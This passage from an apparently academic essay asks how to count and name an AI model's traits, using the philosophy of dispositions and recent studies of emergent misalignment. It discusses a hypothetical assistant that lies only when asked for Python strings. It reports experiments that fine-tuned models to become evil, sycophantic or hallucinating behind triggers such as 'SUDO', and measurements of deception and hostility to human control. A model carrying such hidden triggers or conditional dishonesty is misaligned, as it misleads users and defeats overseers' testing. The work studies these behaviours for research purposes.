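where L(C) is the number of bits needed to state the conditions and rates, y_i is what the model did on prompt i, and p_C(y_i) is the probability that the conditions gave to it. The lower score wins. Including L(C) matters because activations consist of thousands of numbers, and a method that could use them freely might win just by drawing more distinctions. But there is no neutral vocabulary for L(C), so the researcher should also compare the predictions alone, with the same number of kinds on each side.

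The held-out prompts would probably determine how informative the experiment was. If they resembled the prompts used to estimate the rates, both sets of conditions might predict behaviour well, much as "attacks rivals" and "attacks things that are red underneath" both describe a stickleback in its own stream. The researcher should include many prompts on which the two groupings disagree. For example, people might group "answer as a Python string" with "put the answer in quotation marks", while the model's activations separate them. Other prompts could have similar activations but opposite meanings, as instructions with and without "never" might.

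The researcher should test whether an unrelated model's activations predict the behaviour equally well, which would mean that the successful categories are not specific to the model under test. Comparing predictions from the human labels alone with predictions from the labels and activations together would show whether the activations add anything. The researcher should also repeat the fine-tuning from several random starting points, since Dubiński and colleagues found that identical data could produce quite different boundaries.

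If categories based on the model's activations clearly predict behaviour better than people's categories do, this could be because the model sorts prompts in a way that people can't follow, or because people overlooked a distinction they would find easy to understand. To tell these apart, the researcher could show the activation-based groups to new people and ask them to describe each one. If others could then use the descriptions to sort new prompts correctly, the condition would be natural for both people and the model.

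None of the studies above made this comparison. Krahé came closest in research on people, by testing whether each person's behaviour matched their own view of the situations. Zhang, Wang and Su studied models using human categories for both traits and situations. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues predicted models' behaviour from activations, but had no human categories for comparison. Adding human labels to their 1,414 everyday questions would be enough for a first comparison.

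## One trait with exceptions or several traits

Even perfect predictions would not settle how many traits a model has. Suppose a tester knows for certain that the assistant lies whenever a user asks for a Python string and answers every other question honestly. The tester could still describe it in at least three ways:

1. The masking description: the assistant has one disposition to answer every question honestly, and the Python instruction masks it.
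2. The narrow description: the assistant has one disposition to answer honestly when nobody asks for a Python string.
3. The double description: the assistant has two dispositions, one to answer honestly when its feature for Python requests is inactive and one to lie when that feature is active.

All three descriptions fit the honest answers, but only the double description predicts the lies. A mask only stops a disposition from showing, so the masking description would also fit an assistant that refused to answer in Python strings. The narrow description doesn't cover Python requests. A tester who prefers the masking or narrow description has to add a separate statement about lying, which removes most of the advantage of counting only one trait.

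### Masks and finks

Philosophers distinguish masks from finks, which remove a disposition just as it would be tested. Handfield and Bird's *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks* gives the example of a fire in a fireplace that would burn down the house if it got too hot. A sprinkler that puts out the overheated fire is a fink, because the fire loses its power to destroy the house. Steel plates that drop around the fireplace are a mask, because the fire burns as fiercely as before but can't spread.

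Both finks and masks could affect a language model. A company's software might load different weights into an honest assistant whenever someone requests a Python string, which would be a fink. Or it might leave the weights alone and change the assistant's answers afterwards, which would be a mask. Either way, the original assistant would be honest and the software would cause the falsehoods.

The assistant in the running example is different because the link between Python strings and lying is in its own weights. Handfield and Bird argue that a thing with an interfering factor inside it lacks the disposition, rather than having it masked. They adapt a story from Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), in which a sorcerer watches over a glass and will make it unbreakable the moment anyone strikes it. Lewis considers this glass fragile because it is exactly like the unprotected glasses from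 the same production line. In Handfield and Bird's version, the sorcerer enchants the glass in advance, so that its own properties would make it lose its brittle structure when struck. They think it plausible that this glass is not fragile.

In their other example, Joon is lactose intolerant and mixes the enzyme lactase into his milky drinks, while Jim's body produces lactase naturally. Neither feels ill after drinking milk, but it would be absurd to say that Jim is also lactose intolerant and that his own lactase masks the intolerance.

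Handfield and Bird discuss a puzzle about rules that Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein. Don uses "plus" to mean addition. Van uses it to mean "quus", which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If neither has yet worked with a number of 57 or more, their answers so far are identical. C. B. Martin and John Heil hold that someone like Don has a disposition to add correctly, and that finks or masks explain his mistakes. Handfield and Bird reply that people often make mistakes because of their own poor memory or concentration, and that such internal causes are incompatible with the disposition.

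By this reasoning, the masking description of the assistant is false. But the standard is so strict that nobody would have a disposition to add any two numbers correctly, and no model that ever misleads a user through its own fault would have a disposition to answer every question honestly. Relaxing the standard to require honesty in only a suitable proportion of cases might make the masking description acceptable again, because requests for Python strings are rare.

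Lewis also allows internal finks. On his analysis, two of a glass's own properties can give it both a disposition to break if struck and a disposition not to break if struck, as long as one of the dispositions would vanish when tested. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several later philosophers have also defended internal masks or finks. Turyn, in *On dispositional masks*, mentions drunkenness, an internal state that interferes with some of a person's abilities without seeming to remove them.

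Whether the assistant has a trait also depends on what counts as the assistant. Handfield and Bird point out that uranium on its own can be disposed to melt down even though the uranium together with its safety mechanism is not. Developers often store the results of fine-tuning as a small set of added weights, separate from the original model. The original model could then be honest while the combination, which users talk to, is not.

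### When is a cue an interference?

A copy of the assistant that never receives the Python instruction answers honestly, just as a glass without packing breaks when struck. The instruction resembles the packing if it is part of the surroundings, but the blow if it is part of what the user asked. We can't tell which it is from its being outside the model, because the whole prompt is outside the model, including the question. People normally treat a requested format as part of the request, so human categories affect how we classify the instruction before anyone has looked inside the model.

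A researcher could look at the causal process instead. Turyn says that a masked disposition fails to show because something interrupts the chain of causes that would otherwise produce its manifestation. Finding the true answer in the assistant's activations at a middle layer, with the lie appearing only later, would be weak evidence of such an interruption, since any liar has to represent the truth to avoid it. It would be better evidence for masking if the components that produce honest answers to other questions were also active on Python requests, but another component outweighed them. Switching off the Python feature wouldn't help to decide between the three descriptions, since under all of them we would expect the assistant to then answer honestly.

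The cue's other effects also seem relevant. A garbled prompt might make a model worse at arithmetic and translation as well as less truthful, so it makes sense to call the garbling an interference. The Python instruction changes only whether the assistant tells the truth, which is a reason to include the instruction in the trait's condition.

Turyn adopts the idea that a disposition has suitable background circumstances as well as a stimulus and a manifestation. An interior designer may truly say that a television set is disposed to break when dropped, while a construction worker truly says that it isn't, because they have different surroundings in mind. Similarly, a tourist office could reasonably regard the Python instruction as a rare disturbance. At a software company where half of all requests ask for Python strings, the assistant would be honest only half the time, and it would be odd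 to call half of its work a disturbance. The assistant is the same in both places, so on this approach the number of its traits depends partly on who is using it.

One could avoid the problem by writing every exception into the condition, as the narrow description does, instead of treating any of them as masks. Turyn objects that infinitely many things can mask a disposition, so the list would never end. Replacing the list with "under ideal conditions" would make the claim trivial. Even a sheet of paper would break if dropped under ideal conditions for breaking, and every model is likewise honest under ideal conditions for honesty.

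Turyn also points out that if the laws of nature involve chance, even a complete description of the circumstances may leave the outcome open. For example, the same prompt can produce different answers from a language model. Turyn thinks a mask may only make a manifestation less likely, as bubble wrap might reduce a glass's chance of breaking from 100% to 10%. So one honest answer in a Python string would not show that the instruction had no effect.

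These objections are convincing against the demand to list every exception, but not against listing one that is known to matter. Using the earlier method of counting bits, a tester can reasonably include only exceptions that save more bits than they take to state. Lewis suspected that the choice between masks and fuller conditions may be only "a difference between styles of book-keeping". He added that even someone who says antidotes mask a poison's disposition to kill would want to say that the poison kills if swallowed without its antidote. Likewise, a tester who prefers the masking description would still need to tell programmers about Python strings.

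### Courage in rough weather

The narrow description might also make the condition so specific that "honest" no longer suits the disposition. John Doris argued in *Lack of Character* (2002) that psychologists have found little evidence for broad traits such as courage, but have found evidence for local traits, which appear reliably in narrowly described circumstances. Someone might be courageous when sailing in rough weather with friends but timid on a battlefield.

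One of Doris's main examples was an experiment that Alice Isen and Paula Levin published in 1972. Of 16 people who had just found a dime in a telephone booth, 14 helped a stranger pick up some dropped papers, compared with 1 of 25 people who hadn't found one. Later attempts to repeat the result had mixed success. But even if "helpful after finding a dime" predicted behaviour well, few people would regard it as a kind of compassion.

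Doris's critics replied in several ways. Gopal Sreenivasan argued that children in some famous honesty tests may have understood the situations differently from the researchers. A child who pockets coins left in an empty classroom might consider it "finders keepers", not stealing. Sreenivasan's objection resembles Bem and Allen's complaint about experimenters who group situations for their subjects. Rachana Kamtekar argued that virtue concerns how people reason about their whole situation, so consistent behaviour in a few experiments is a poor test of it. Robert Adams was more willing to accept narrow dispositions, but thought they could be parts of a broader virtue.

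These replies suggest that an exception's size matters less than whether it is compatible with the concern behind the trait. A model that plays villains on request may make far more false statements than our assistant does in Python strings. But role-play is compatible with a concern for honesty because it deceives nobody, while lying in Python strings isn't.

On Adams's approach, an assistant can have part of a trait. An assistant that is honest about medicine, law and history has several of the parts of honesty, even if one is missing. A description as narrow as "honest about lighthouses" may be perfectly accurate, but a listener who heard only "honest" would trust the assistant about much else. The trait word seems to stop being appropriate when ordinary listeners would draw false conclusions from it, and this does not happen at any particular length of condition.

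### Several personas in one model

The double description can lead to the bolder claim that one model has several characters. The models that Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned gave many kinds of harmful answers when prompts resembled the training data. One reading is that fine-tuning gave them conditional personas, so that they behave like a decent assistant in most conversations and like a malicious one when the right cue appears. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes a line of research that attributes emergent misalignment to a misaligned persona that fine-tuning strengthens.

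A persona is worth adding to the description if it predicts that many traits will change together. Suppose eight of a model's traits change when the answer must be a Python string, and stating that condition takes 125 bits, as in the earlier estimate. Stating the condition separately for each trait takes 8 × 125 = 1,000 bits. Stating it once, with one extra bit per trait to record whether it changes, takes 125 + 8 = 133 bits. But if each trait changed under a different condition, the tester would have to state all eight conditions, and a persona would save no bits.

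*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes character from persona, although the word "persona" can be used for both. It defines character as a lasting internal disposition that a model learns in training, and a persona as the outward expression of that disposition, which an input can activate or suppress. On this view, a model could have a malicious character and still behave well on almost every prompt.

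In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, to show an evil, sycophantic or hallucinating character only after a trigger. For each character they used 500 examples with a trigger, such as "persona: evil" or "SUDO", and 500 that paired the same questions with good answers and had no trigger. The models then showed the trained trait strongly with the trigger and hardly at all without it. The other two traits stayed low even with the trigger, so a cue can switch on one bad trait without bringing on a generally bad persona.

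Su and colleagues also measured how far an evil model's activations pointed along a direction associated with evil. The activations moved sharply along this direction when the trigger was present and stayed near their usual level when it was absent. Larger movements accompanied more evil answers. They acknowledge that this evidence is correlational.

Their distinction helps explain how ordinary tests can miss a disposition, but it doesn't settle whether the model has one trait or several. The training data contained as many good answers as bad ones. One could say that the model has an evil character that stays hidden without the trigger, a good character that the trigger suppresses, or both. Calling the evil character "latent" is no reason to treat it as the real one.

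The idea of a latent character also needs a limit. Geng and colleagues found that a model would give cruel answers when told to play a cruel person. If every behaviour that a prompt can produce counts as a latent character, a capable model has a vast number of them. Su and colleagues could exclude these by requiring that the character come from training after pretraining, but that would also exclude any lasting disposition a model might learn during pretraining.

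### Does "misaligned" name one trait?

We can also ask whether the behaviours that people group under one trait word belong together. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets, which gave 104 combinations. They measured eight behaviours separately: abuse, hostility to human control, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy. For each behaviour b, they compared its rate before fine-tuning, r_b(M), with its rate afterwards, r_b(M'):

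Δ_b = (r_b(M') − r_b(M)) / (1 − r_b(M))

A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model now always shows the behaviour. The denominator can make modest changes look large. Gemma-4-31B was already deceptive in about 70% of relevant answers, so an average rise of about 12 percentage points produced a Δ of about 0.42.

Models with the same overall rate of misalignment often differed in how they were misaligned. Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on a standard set of eight open-ended questions. In 68% of these pairs, the two models' changes in at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20. Models trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of zero on those questions, but their discrimination had risen by 0.18.

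This suggests several traits, but the eight behaviours also tended to rise together. The researchers worked out how many independent dimensions the changes effectively had. If s_i is the share of the variation along axis i, the number is

D = 1 / Σ s_i²

D was 1.63, where 1 would mean that all the variation lay along one axis and 8 that it was spread evenly over eight. The first axis, on which all eight behaviours increased together, accounted for 77.5% of the variation. The second, dominated by deception, accounted for 9.8%, and the third, dominated by weapons help, for 4.1%.

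All eight behaviours would rise together across models if the training affected some models more strongly than others, even if the behaviours had separate causes within each model. This calculation therefore does not establish that "misaligned" names one trait with a few loosely attached parts. The researchers had subtracted each dataset's average beforehand, so much of the remaining variation was between models. Ministral-3-14B changed a great deal on most behaviours, while Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed on any, possibly because the fine-tuning method reached only some parts of its network. There was also only one training run per combination, and language models judged the answers.

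The behaviour categories themselves may be too broad. The rise in sycophancy came from political questions (0.25) and one set of factual questions (0.13). On tests with follow-ups such as "Are you sure?", the average change was close to zero, though the estimate was imprecise. "Sycophantic" therefore covers situations in which fine-tuning had different effects. Deception, hallucination and sycophancy can all lead to false answers, so someone who calls a model dishonest may be combining three tendencies that don't always change together.

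Human categories also determined which answers counted as emergent misalignment. Domingues and colleagues sorted the test prompts into 15 subjects, such as medicine and law, and excluded those on the same subject as the training data. A model might group prompts differently. If it grouped a legal question with its medical training examples because both were requests for professional advice, a misaligned answer would count as emergent even though the question was in the same category as the training data for the model.

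### Four kinds of condition

The main positions give different verdicts on an assistant that is honest except under some condition. The table covers four kinds of exception.

| The exception is simple for | Example | Human categories | The model's own features | Categories useful to many inquirers | Different rankings for different jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | The question is about medicine | One limited trait, easy to describe | Two dispositions | A good boundary for describing traits | Suitable for most jobs |
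| People only | The question has an even number of spaces | An odd exception that people can state | No simple disposition | A poor boundary, since few have a use for it | Suitable for stating a rule, poor for predicting what a model learns |
| The model only | A boundary taught with an invented token | One flawed trait | Two dispositions | Outside the overlap between people and models | Suitable for prediction, poor for judging character |
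| Neither | Questions drawn by lottery | One flawed trait | No simple disposition, unless training creates a feature | A poor boundary | Useful mainly for explaining how the trainer chose the cases |

The table has no column for realists such as Sider, because nobody knows how to find the real divisions that would decide their verdicts. The Python exception is also hard to place. It takes only a few words of English to state, so by length it belongs in the first row. But the case for human categories requires people to see the remaining questions as one kind of situation, and by that standard the exception is closer to the third row. Two people who agree about the model's features could therefore disagree about the assistant because they measure human simplicity differently.

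Much of the disagreement in the table disappears if we separate what the model is disposed to do from whether we should call it "honest". A list of conditions, with the probability of an honest answer under each, describes what the model is disposed to do. In the row for the invented token, "one flawed trait" and "two dispositions" can both fit the same list, so better measurements may correct the list but won't determine how many traits to count.

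Whether the model counts as honest depends on what people want from honesty and which exceptions they excuse. It may also depend on how the true answers come about. Lewis imagines someone who hates styrofoam and tears up any styrofoam dish when he hears it being struck. The dish ends up broken, but calling it fragile seems at best misleading, because fragile things normally break by a more direct process. The word "lethal" also covers indirect processes. HIV is a lethal virus even though it damages the body's defences and leaves other infections to kill the patient.

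Suppose a separate program corrects the assistant's lies before anyone reads them. A buyer who cares only about getting true answers could treat "honest" like "lethal" and call the whole service honest. Someone judging the assistant's character would probably treat the word more like "fragile" and give the assistant no credit for the program's corrections.
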